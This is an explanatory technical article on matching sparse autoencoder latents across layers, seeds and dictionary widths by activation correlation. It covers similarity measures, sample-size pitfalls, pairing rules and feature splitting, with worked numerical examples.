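# Matching sparse autoencoder latents across layers and dictionaries by activation correlation

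## Sparse autoencoder latents and why they need matching

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into interpretable parts. The SAE's learned units are its latents, and the full set of them is its dictionary. A language model may have dozens of SAEs, often one per layer, each with its own dictionary. Latent matching means finding which latent in one dictionary, if any, corresponds to a given latent in another. A common method is to record both SAEs' latent activations on the same text and look for pairs that rise and fall together.

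The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Individual neurons make poor units for this work because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes superposition as the explanation, meaning that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons if each property gets its own combination of neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those combinations.

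### The residual stream

Transformer language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer in turn computes an output from the current vector and adds it back to that vector, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. The running vector, called the residual stream, therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

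Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Neighbouring layers should therefore share much of their content, which is the main reason to expect their latents to correspond at all. The stream also has no privileged axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. The vector's individual coordinates thus have no special meaning, and researchers have to search for meaningful directions.

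### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE handles one activation vector at a time. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder multiplies the vector x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Entry i of f(x) is the activation of latent i on that token, and the latent fires when this number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few latents that fired:

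$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here d_i is the latent's decoder direction, column i of the decoder matrix. A latent therefore consists of a rule for when to fire and a direction to add when it does.

Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training adds a penalty on the total size of the activations to keep most of them there.
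- TopK, which Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lists JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens during training. The choice of activation function has some effect on matching because it determines which weak activations count as firings and which become zero.

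*Qwen-Scope* is a public suite of SAEs that the Qwen Team (2026) trained on its own language models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the residual stream is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and each of the model's 28 layers has its own SAE with about 32,000 latents. At most 50 or 100 of these latents fire on any one token, depending on the version.

Training reduces the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. The difference, x minus x̂, is the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report it as the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, which can understate how much the dictionary misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of many models, most of the variance lies along a single direction, which an SAE can reproduce almost perfectly. Its dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the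 total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, the top of a range that started at 12% across the models tested. A model's activations can therefore contain a property that no latent in the dictionary represents, so a latent without a counterpart in the next dictionary is weak evidence that the model has dropped anything.

This is also why it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a learned unit of an SAE and for whatever that unit picks out in the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) reserves "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behaviour, which a latent may or may not capture.

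### Why the numbers do not line up

Researchers refer to latents by their position in the dictionary. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) write 4/3465 for latent 3465 in the layer-4 dictionary of GPT-2 small. They used 12 public dictionaries of 24,576 latents each, so there are twelve latents numbered 3465, which have only the number in common. The one at layer 2 appears to do nothing, since Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists no known activations for it. Latents that do match have unrelated numbers. Balcells and colleagues traced a latent for panic through six successive dictionaries, where it appears as 0/21891, 1/19235, 2/20272, 3/18762, 4/17895 and 5/21017.

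The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary because the reconstruction is a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Exchanging latents 3465 and 7 in a trained SAE means swapping two rows of the encoder matrix, two entries of its bias and two columns of the decoder matrix (and, in a JumpReLU SAE, two thresholds). This leaves every reconstruction and the training loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore favours no particular order, and a latent's position depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

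If two dictionaries differed only in the order of their latents, matching would only require finding the right reordering. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses roughly this as its standard for a well-behaved SAE: independent trainings on unlimited data should yield nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from trivial differences such as order. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which proposes a training method that reduces the ambiguity of order, cites a proof that a TopK SAE's latents are unique up to order and scale if it reaches exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. Real dictionaries are far from meeting that condition, since they leave 12% to 33% of the relevant variance unexplained.

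Separately trained dictionaries also divide the activations differently. Delisle and Tan cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which found that SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B from different random starts shared only about 30% of their latents. Dictionary size matters too. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. That latent had no single counterpart in a dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on the same model. The larger dictionary had three base64 latents: one fired mostly on letters within base64 strings, another mostly on digits, and a third on strings that encode ordinary text.

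Two dictionaries can differ in any of the following:

- the layer whose activations they describe
- their width, meaning the number of latents
- the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data
- the text from which the training activations came
- the checkpoint, meaning the saved stage of the language model's own training at which researchers collected the activations

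The last can be easy to overlook, but an SAE for an early checkpoint describes a network with different weights from the finished one. Published comparisons often vary several of these at once. For example, the Qwen Team released dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for the same layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the wider ones also allow twice as many latents to fire on each token. Either change could explain why a latent in one dictionary has no match in the other.

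### Three meanings of "the same feature"

The claim that two latents capture the same feature could mean that they fire on the same tokens, write in the same direction, or have the same effect on the model's output. Each of these meanings calls for a different test.

To test the first, researchers run the same text through both SAEs, record each latent's activation on every token, and measure how closely the activations agree, usually by Pearson correlation. The latents can come from different layers, or even different models, as long as the tokens line up.

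Two latents can be compared without any text by measuring the angle between their decoder directions. The angle is meaningful only if both directions lie in the same space. Two SAEs at the same point in the same model meet this condition. SAEs at different layers of one model meet it more loosely, because both layers describe the same residual stream at different depths. SAEs from separately trained models don't meet it unless the models' spaces are aligned first.

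To compare two latents by their effect on the output, one can subtract each latent's contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) separately from the model's activations, run the rest of the model, and record how the output changes. One then compares the two latents' changes over many tokens. This method comes closest to measuring what the latents do in the model, but it takes far more computation than the alternatives.

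These tests can give different results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two do not constrain each other, even for SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together in fixed proportion. The base64 latents are a milder example from a real dictionary. The latent for letters and the one for digits fire on different tokens, yet Bricken and colleagues found that they raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, with the main difference that the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less.

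A reader who goes by written labels could easily take matching latents for different ones. Neuronpedia attaches short descriptions, written by a language model, to many latents. In the panic chain, these range from 'instances of the word "panic"' at layer 2 to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4, although every latent in the chain correlates with the next at 0.96 or higher.

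### Where matching by activation came from

Matching units by activation correlation predates SAEs for language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same units. As with SAE latents, the units couldn't be matched by position, because reordering the units within a layer need not change what the network computes. The researchers therefore recorded every unit's activations on a common set of images and correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of another. They chose correlation because it ignores differences in the overall scale of activations.

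Many units had near-perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, the correlation of a unit with its best partner ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Li and colleagues suspected that networks sometimes use different numbers of units for the same content. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five, leaving one unit without a match. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which detects forms of dependence that correlation can miss, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They did not compare units between different layers.

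Bricken and colleagues applied the approach to SAEs in 2023. They trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in random seed, then trained an SAE on each transformer's 512 neurons rather than its residual stream. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the highest Pearson correlation over 40,960,000 tokens. The best match for an Arabic script latent had a correlation of 0.91. The median best correlation across the dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way.

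They took this as evidence that the latents reflect something beyond one particular model. The gap is large enough to be persuasive, though part of it may arise because each latent was compared with 4,096 candidates and each neuron with only 512. The weaker matches are harder to interpret because the two SAEs were trained on different transformers and different tokens. A low correlation could mean that the transformers had learned different features or only that the dictionaries had divided the same features differently. Bricken and colleagues mention both possibilities.

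The researchers also tested whether latents that fire together have the same effect on the model's output. In a one-layer model, they could directly estimate how much a latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Latents agreed much less in these effects than in their activations. The effects of the two Arabic latents correlated at only 0.23, and one pair with an activation correlation of 0.98 had negatively correlated effects. Both latents in that pair fire on "pone", from an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE, and both predict the full stop that follows it in citations. They differ in their small effects on thousands of tokens that were unlikely to come next. When the researchers counted only the effect on the token that actually followed, agreement in effect largely tracked agreement in activation. They concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for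 similarity in both activation and effect, but limited the claim to their one-layer model. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a latent's contribution before it reaches the output, so the proxy would need to be tested again there.

In another experiment, they shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents still fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Two such latents from unrelated networks would correlate almost perfectly because the text is the same, but the match would reveal little about what either network had learned.

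In 2024, Balcells and colleagues extended activation matching from separate models to successive layers of one model. They compared every latent in each layer of GPT-2 small with every latent in the next layer over 10 million tokens. The basic procedure has changed little since. *SharedSAE* (2026), which presents a single dictionary for several language models, uses separately trained SAEs as a baseline and pairs each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlate most highly with its own.

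## Measuring how similarly two latents activate

An activation similarity compares two latents from different dictionaries by reducing their activations on the same N-token text to a single score. Here a_t and b_t are the two latents' activations on token t. When direction matters, a belongs to the earlier layer and b to the later one.

### Pearson correlation and its uncentred version

Pearson correlation compares each activation with the latent's own average over all N tokens, written ā or b̄:

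$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The numerator grows when both latents are above their averages on the same tokens. The denominator removes differences in scale, so multiplying all of one latent's activations by ten leaves r unchanged. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this formula for SAEs trained on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They note that every example has equal weight, including those on which a latent does not activate.

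Sparse latents are inactive on almost every token, so the correlation r between two of them can hardly fall below zero. Two latents that each fire at constant strength on 0.1% of tokens, and never on the same one, have a correlation of about −0.001. A pair that systematically never fires together therefore has almost the same r as an unrelated pair.

The uncentred version leaves out the averages:

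$$c = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

This normalised mean product is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, and it lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative. Suvorikova and colleagues use it as their activation similarity, and *Feature Lottery?* (2026) uses it to follow latents through training. Balcells and colleagues tried it but warn against calling it "cosine similarity", since readers could confuse it with the cosine between decoder directions.

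The two versions give nearly the same score for rare latents. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, the square of its average activation is at most p times its average squared activation, so subtracting the average changes little when p is small. The versions can differ more for frequent latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire at constant strength on half of all tokens have a Pearson correlation of 0 but an uncentred score of 0.5. If they each fire on 5% of tokens instead, the uncentred score is 0.05.

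Both formulas depend on how strongly the latents fire as well as where. Suppose two latents fire on the same 1,000 tokens out of a million. If the first latent's activation is 3 and the second's is 1 on half of those tokens, and the values are reversed on the other half, their correlation is only 0.60.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) correlated latents from Pythia-160M, a transformer, with latents from Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on individual tokens, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers attribute these lower scores to paired latents responding to the same theme but firing most strongly on different examples of it. Latents whose best correlation fell below about 0.2 were usually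 uninterpretable. Any single cut-off is therefore hard to justify, since a correlation of 0.6 can be respectable for a complex latent but poor for one that detects commas.

### Measures that count firings

The remaining measures ignore strength. A threshold first labels each latent active or inactive on each token. Let n_a and n_b be the numbers of tokens on which the earlier and the later latent are active, and n_ab the number on which both are. Then:

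$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a+n_b-n_{ab}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_b}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires, and necessity is the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires. Despite their causal-sounding names, sufficiency and necessity are only conditional frequencies, so a necessity of 1 does not mean that removing the earlier latent would stop the later one from firing.

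Pearson correlation can use the same active-or-inactive labels, coded as 1 and 0. In that form it is known as the phi coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) applies to latents within a single dictionary:

$$\phi = \frac{N\,n_{ab}-n_a n_b}{\sqrt{n_a(N-n_a)\,n_b(N-n_b)}}$$

Suppose that in a text of 1,000,000 tokens, the earlier latent fires on 1,000 tokens, the later one on 800, and both on 760. At least one fires on 1,000 + 800 − 760 = 1,040 tokens, so the Jaccard similarity is 760/1,040, or 0.73. Sufficiency is 760/1,000 = 0.76 and necessity is 760/800 = 0.95. The binary Pearson correlation is 0.85.

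The table compares this pair with two others. In the second pair, the later latent fires on only 100 tokens, all of them among the 1,000 on which the earlier latent fires. In the third, the two latents fire on 1,000 and 800 tokens but never on the same one. The last row gives the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of all tokens on which either both latents fire or neither does. *The Geometry of Concepts* also lists this measure.

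| Measure | Mostly overlapping (1,000 / 800 / 760) | Contained (1,000 / 100 / 100) | Disjoint (1,000 / 800 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Necessity | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Binary Pearson | 0.85 | 0.32 | −0.001 |
| Binary uncentred | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.9997 | 0.9991 | 0.9982 |

In the first pair, the high necessity means that the later latent rarely fires without the earlier one. The lower sufficiency reflects the 240 tokens where the earlier latent fires and the later one does not. The later latent is therefore somewhat narrower. Jaccard and Pearson are symmetric in the two latents, so they cannot show which one is narrower. For rare latents, the binary Pearson correlation is close to the geometric mean of necessity and sufficiency (here the square root of 0.95 × 0.76), which does not show how much the two differ.

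In the contained pair, the later latent fires only on tokens where the earlier one is active, as would happen if the earlier latent detected a word everywhere and the later one detected only one use of it. Necessity is therefore 1, but Pearson correlation is 0.32 and Jaccard similarity is 0.10, so a search for only high Pearson correlations would miss the relation.

Necessity has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when two latents are unrelated. If the earlier latent fires on half of all tokens, its necessity for an unrelated later latent will be about 0.5. Researchers correct for this with lift, which divides necessity by the earlier latent's firing rate across all tokens. In the worked example, the earlier latent fires on 0.1% of all tokens but on 95% of the tokens where the later latent fires, a lift of 950. Peng and colleagues require a lift of at least 5 before they treat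 one latent as containing another. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, require more than 2. A latent that fires on half of all tokens cannot pass either test, because its lift cannot exceed 2.

The simple matching coefficient is useless here. It gives 0.998 to two latents that never fire together, because both are inactive on almost every token. Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency avoid this problem by ignoring tokens on which neither latent fires.

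### Six billion pairs in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues computed four of these measures (Pearson, Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency) for every pair of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 latents per layer, two adjacent layers give about 604 million pairs of latents. The model's 12 dictionaries form 11 adjacent pairs, so there are more than 6 billion pairs of latents in total.

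The researchers took one pair of layers at a time and processed the text in batches of 32 passages of 128 tokens. For each batch, they ran the model, computed both layers' latent activations, updated a set of running totals and discarded the activations. Storing all the activations to compare later was not feasible, because twelve dictionaries of 24,576 latents produce about 3 trillion activations over 10 million tokens.

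This works because Pearson correlation depends on the individual activations only through a few sums. Write S_a and S_b for the sums of the two latents' activations, S_aa and S_bb for the sums of their squares, and S_ab for the sum of their products. The formula for r then becomes:

$$r = \frac{N S_{ab} - S_a S_b}{\sqrt{(N S_{aa}-S_a^2)(N S_{bb}-S_b^2)}}$$

Only S_ab needs an entry for every pair of latents; the other four sums are kept per latent and take almost no memory. A single matrix product, which GPUs compute quickly, gives a batch's contribution to all 604 million entries. At four bytes per entry, the table takes about 2.4 gigabytes, regardless of the length of the text. The other three measures need only counts, which accumulate in the same way.

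For their counts, Balcells and colleagues treated a latent as active on a token if its activation was at least 20% of its maximum over a sample of 17.5 million tokens. Pearson correlation needs no such threshold, and they computed it from the original activations.

The final scores took up about 100 gigabytes. Most were close to zero, and the researchers set everything below 0.1 to zero. This is harmless for finding near-duplicates but can remove one direction of an asymmetric relation. If a later latent fires on 5% of the tokens that activate an earlier one and nowhere else, its necessity of 1 is kept, but its sufficiency and Jaccard similarity, both 0.05, become zero.

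Even this method takes a lot of computation for larger dictionaries. Comparing one dictionary of 65,536 latents with one of 131,072 involves 8.6 billion pairs, more than all 11 comparisons in GPT-2 small combined. Peng and colleagues, who worked at these widths with almost 90 million texts, first compressed each latent's activations into 512 numbers that roughly preserve similarities. They used these numbers to pick 32 candidate partners per latent in each direction, then computed the exact correlation only for the candidates. This shortcut can miss good partners, so the number of matches they report is a lower bound.

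### How much text rare latents need

A latent that fires once in a million tokens will fire about ten times in a sample of 10 million, so any score for it depends on those few tokens. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlations may be spurious when two latents fire together fewer than about ten times.

Such correlations can be very high. Suppose two latents each fire on ten tokens out of 10 million. Each has nine weak firings, with an activation of 5, on tokens where the other doesn't fire. Their tenth firing is on the same token, perhaps a garbled string, with an activation of 50 for both. The Pearson correlation is 0.92, almost entirely because of that one token. Counting firings instead doesn't necessarily help. The Jaccard similarity is a reasonable 0.05 if every activation above zero counts, but it rises to 1 with a cut-off at 20% of the maximum, because only the shared token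 remains.

Chance overlap would be a smaller danger if tokens were independent. Two unrelated latents that each fire on five tokens in 10 million will share a token in about one pair out of 400,000. Among 604 million such pairs, that would produce about 1,500 accidental overlaps, but most would score only about 0.2. Real tokens are not independent, because they come in documents, and a long or duplicated document can make two unrelated latents fire together many times.

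Balcells and colleagues ran two checks on their sample size. In the first, they counted the pairs of latents that fired together ten or fewer times in samples of different lengths. Between layers 4 and 5, these pairs made up at least 96% of the total at 2 million tokens and 86% at 10 million. The longer sample therefore gives more pairs enough joint firings to compute a score from, though the scores may still be unreliable. Part of the drop is expected by chance, because accidental joint firings accumulate in a longer sample while the cutoff stays at ten. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens should fire together about twice in 2 million tokens and ten times in 10 million. The remaining 86% is not alarming in itself, since most pairs of latents are unrelated and should rarely fire together.

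The second check compared Pearson correlations computed from 10 million tokens with those computed from 100 million. The average absolute difference between corresponding entries was 0.00019, and the undefined entries overlapped by 97.7%. The researchers attribute the undefined entries to pairs of latents that never fired together. They concluded that using more text made a negligible difference.

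That is right for the matrix as a whole, but the average reveals little about the pairs that matter for matching. A latent typically has a handful of plausible partners among 24,576 candidates, and its scores with the rest are close to zero in both samples. If the longer text had changed every latent's score with its best partner by 0.5, enough to turn a strong match into a weak one, and left all other scores alone, the average difference over all 604 million pairs would have been 0.00002, about a tenth of the reported figure. Over only the 14% of pairs with more than ten joint firings, it would have been 0.00015, still below the reported figure. Rare latents could therefore have had quite unstable matches without visibly affecting the average. A more informative check would look only at pairs that score highly in either sample and group them by their number of joint firings.

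Later work by Peng and colleagues guards against small counts more directly. They accept that one latent contains another only if the two fire together at least 100 times. They also replace the observed share with the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for proportions. Shares of 90 out of 100 and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but their lower ends are 82.6% and 88.0%. In the worked example, the necessity of 760 out of 800 has a lower end of 93.3%. Peng and colleagues treat the interval as a rough screen because their texts include duplicates and the interval doesn't account for testing a very large number of pairs.

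Stecher and colleagues used a much smaller sample of 20,000 token positions and excluded latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of them, or 100 tokens. At layer 2 of the fully trained Pythia-160M, 908 of about 49,000 latents met this threshold. Both latents in the worked example, which fire on 0.1% and 0.08% of tokens, would be excluded. The remaining scores are better supported, but they describe only the most frequently active 2% of the dictionary. When looking for containment, the researchers also redrew the sample 30 times and kept only links that appeared in at least 80% of the redraws.

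Searching for the best partner also inflates scores, because the highest of thousands will look good even if all of them are noise. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) addressed this for ordinary neurons. It took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, measured over 100 million tokens, and subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that other model's neurons. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a GPT-2 medium model. SAE latents would probably beat this baseline too easily, because a random mixture of thousands of sparse latents is no longer sparse. Shuffling the token positions of one latent's activations is a closer comparison, since it preserves how often and how strongly the latent fires.

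### Text, threshold and token alignment

The activation similarity of two latents always depends on the text used to measure it. If one latent fires on "bank" in any sense and another only in the financial sense, they would be almost indistinguishable in a sample of business news. Their correlation would be lower in a mixture of news and nature writing, even though the latents are the same. Suvorikova and colleagues found this dependence on topic in trained SAEs. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text and scored each pair of latents once on each dictionary's collection. The two scores can differ.

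In the GPT-2 experiment, Balcells and colleagues computed similarities on the Pile, which includes web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Neuronpedia lists the SAEs' training dataset as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The scores therefore partly reflect how the latents behave on text the SAEs were not trained on. This may be an advantage for studying the model's general behaviour, but a latent that is rare on web pages could be common in code, or the other way round.

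The weighting of the text also matters, because long documents have more influence than short ones if every token counts equally. Suvorikova and colleagues average within each document first, so that every document counts equally. They also treat documents rather than tokens as the unit of sampling when they estimate uncertainty. This is safer for rare latents, because 760 joint firings on a character's name in one novel are much weaker evidence than 760 spread over hundreds of documents. Even so, in one of their simulations, a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

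The activation threshold can change a score just as much. Balcells and colleagues chose a relative threshold because maximum activations vary widely between latents. A fixed threshold might be higher than every activation of one latent and lower than nearly every activation of another. But a relative threshold depends on the single token with the strongest activation, so a longer sample that contains a stronger one raises the threshold for every other token. A relative threshold can also give a low score to latents that fire on the same tokens. In the earlier example, two latents fire on the same 1,000 tokens with opposite preferences. If the ratio were ten to one instead of three to one, their Jaccard similarity would be 1 with every activation above zero counted, but 0 with the threshold at 20% of the maximum, because each latent would then be active only on its preferred half.

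Researchers have not agreed on an activation threshold. Stecher and colleagues use one millionth, which counts practically every firing, while Peng and colleagues use 0.05 for all latents when they measure containment. Necessity scores are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different thresholds. Low thresholds include weak activations that may be noise, and high ones can make a broad latent look specific by ignoring the contexts in which it fires weakly.

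Finally, the formulas compare activations at the same token. Two layers of one model meet this requirement automatically, since both process the same sequence. If two models divide text into tokens differently, researchers would first have to align their activations by word or character. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two models with the same tokenizer.

Even when two latents are compared on the same tokens, related information may appear at different positions. Wang and colleagues found that when Mamba continues a repeated sequence, it often writes information about a token into its internal state only at the next token. If two latents represented the same thing but one fired a token later than the other, they could look like the disjoint pair in the table, with no joint firings and a Pearson correlation of about zero. Something similar can happen between transformer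 layers, because attention copies information from one token to another. A latent in an earlier layer might fire on a person's first name, and one in a later layer on the surname, after attention has combined the two. Comparing them token by token would show no relation, even if the later latent depended entirely on the earlier one.

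## From similarity scores to matched latents

Researchers need a pairing rule to turn a table of similarity scores into a list of matches. They use at least five such rules, which can produce very different matches from the same table.

### Five pairing rules

Suppose A1 and A2 are latents in one dictionary, B1 and B2 are latents in another, and their similarities are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
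| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

**Best partner with reuse** matches each latent in A to its most similar latent in B and lets several latents share a partner. Li and colleagues call it semi-matching. A1 and A2 both match B1, and B2 is unmatched. The rule takes little compute because it needs only the highest score in each row. The result depends on which dictionary one starts from: if one starts from B, B1 and B2 both match A1, and A2 is unmatched.

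**Greedy one-to-one pairing** matches the two latents with the highest score in the whole table, removes them and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 at 0.90, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.10, for a total of 1.00.

**Hungarian assignment** uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, which leaves out the best single pair. Its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of latents, so it is slow for large dictionaries. When two dictionaries have equal width, it pairs every latent, even those with no real counterpart, so researchers usually discard weak pairs afterwards. Stecher and colleagues, for example, run it on Pearson correlations and accept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

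**Maximum matching** applies the threshold first. It draws an edge between any two latents whose similarity is at least, say, 0.7, and then finds the largest number of one-to-one pairs along those edges. The example has three edges and allows at most two pairs, again A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.

**Exclusive matching** keeps an edge only if neither of its latents has another edge. In the example, A1 has edges to both B1 and B2, and B1 has edges to both A1 and A2, so every edge shares a latent with another edge and none is kept. Peng and colleagues use both maximum and exclusive matching, with a default threshold of 0.7.

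| Rule | Pairs | Total similarity | Share of A matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partner with reuse | A1–B1, A2–B1 | 1.70 | 100% |
| Greedy | A1–B1, A2–B2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 1.65 | 100% |
| Maximum matching | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 1.65 | 100% |
| Exclusive matching | none | 0 | 0% |

Hungarian assignment and maximum matching agree here, but they can differ. Suppose the scores were 0.95 for A1–B1, 0.60 for A2–B2, 0.72 for A1–B2 and 0.71 for A2–B1. Hungarian assignment would choose the first two pairs because their total is 1.55, compared with 1.43 for the other two. A threshold of 0.7 would then leave only A1–B1. Maximum matching would instead find two matches, A1–B2 and A2–B1. It is better for counting how many latents could have a counterpart, but it identifies the counterparts poorly because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold.

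### When the choice of rule matters

Competition of this kind seems to be fairly rare among strong matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* calls Hungarian assignment the more principled choice but reports little difference between it and best partner with reuse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which also studies SAEs trained from different seeds, uses best partner with reuse because it takes much less computation and gives each latent its own stability score. Switching to Hungarian assignment barely changed which latents had a match, and the intersection of the two sets was 97.8% of their union. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of decoder directions had a match under maximum matching, and 25% to 57% under the much stricter exclusive matching.

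The pairing rules differ more on weak matches than on strong ones. Li and colleagues compared one-to-one matching with a rule that gives each unit its most correlated partner, even if another unit already has that partner. In their image classifiers, the two rules mostly agreed on highly correlated units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, because a unit whose best partner is assigned elsewhere may be matched with an almost unrelated one. The choice of rule therefore matters most for claims that latents have disappeared, which depend on weak matches.

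Allowing several latents to share the same match gives an average correlation at least as high as any one-to-one assignment. *SharedSAE* allows this when matching the separately trained SAEs that serve as its baseline, which favors the baseline. It counts only latents that fire at least ten times.

Different kinds of match rate are also easy to confuse. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a "fraction paired" and a share of "shared features" for the same two dictionaries. A latent counts as paired if its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the other dictionary exceeds 0.7, so several latents can share a partner. To count as shared, it must have the same Hungarian partner under both encoder and decoder weights, with both cosines above 0.7, so the share of shared features can never exceed the fraction paired.

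### Why splitting defeats one-to-one rules

All one-to-one rules assume that each latent has a single counterpart. Suppose instead that a parent latent in one dictionary corresponds to several children in another. On every token where the parent fires, exactly one child fires, with the same strength and decoder direction as the parent. Together, the children reproduce the parent's contribution exactly.

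A latent's energy is its average squared activation. If m is the parent's energy and m_i the energy of child i, the average product of their activations is also m_i, because the two are equal wherever the child fires. Suvorikova and colleagues give the resulting uncentred similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If a parent has four children of equal energy, each child has a similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5 with the parent. None reaches a threshold of 0.7, so the parent appears to have no match. Two equal children would each score 0.71 and just pass, while three would each score 0.58 and fail.

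Pearson correlation is slightly lower. If the parent fires at constant strength on 2% of tokens and each of its four children on 0.5%, the correlation is 0.496. Stecher and colleagues follow latents between training checkpoints and accept matches at 0.5 or above, so under their rule this split would count as one death and four births.

If the split is uneven, with one child receiving 70% of the parent's energy and three others receiving 10% each, the similarities are 0.84 for the first child and 0.32 for each of the others. The parent now seems to have persisted, and the second dictionary seems to contain three new latents. Nothing is lost in either an even or an uneven split, so whether the parent counts as persistent depends only on how evenly its energy was divided.

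Allowing reuse doesn't solve the problem, because each child's score is the same under every rule. Two other checks can help. Necessity is 1 for every child, since no child fires without the parent. The squared similarities of all the children sum to 1, because their energies sum to the parent's. But in real dictionaries, children can overlap, and unrelated latents can add to the sum.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested how many failed matches are due to splitting, using SAEs for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched latents between SAEs trained from different seeds by Hungarian assignment on decoder cosine similarity. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same for its match. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter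 of the first change's squared size. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed.

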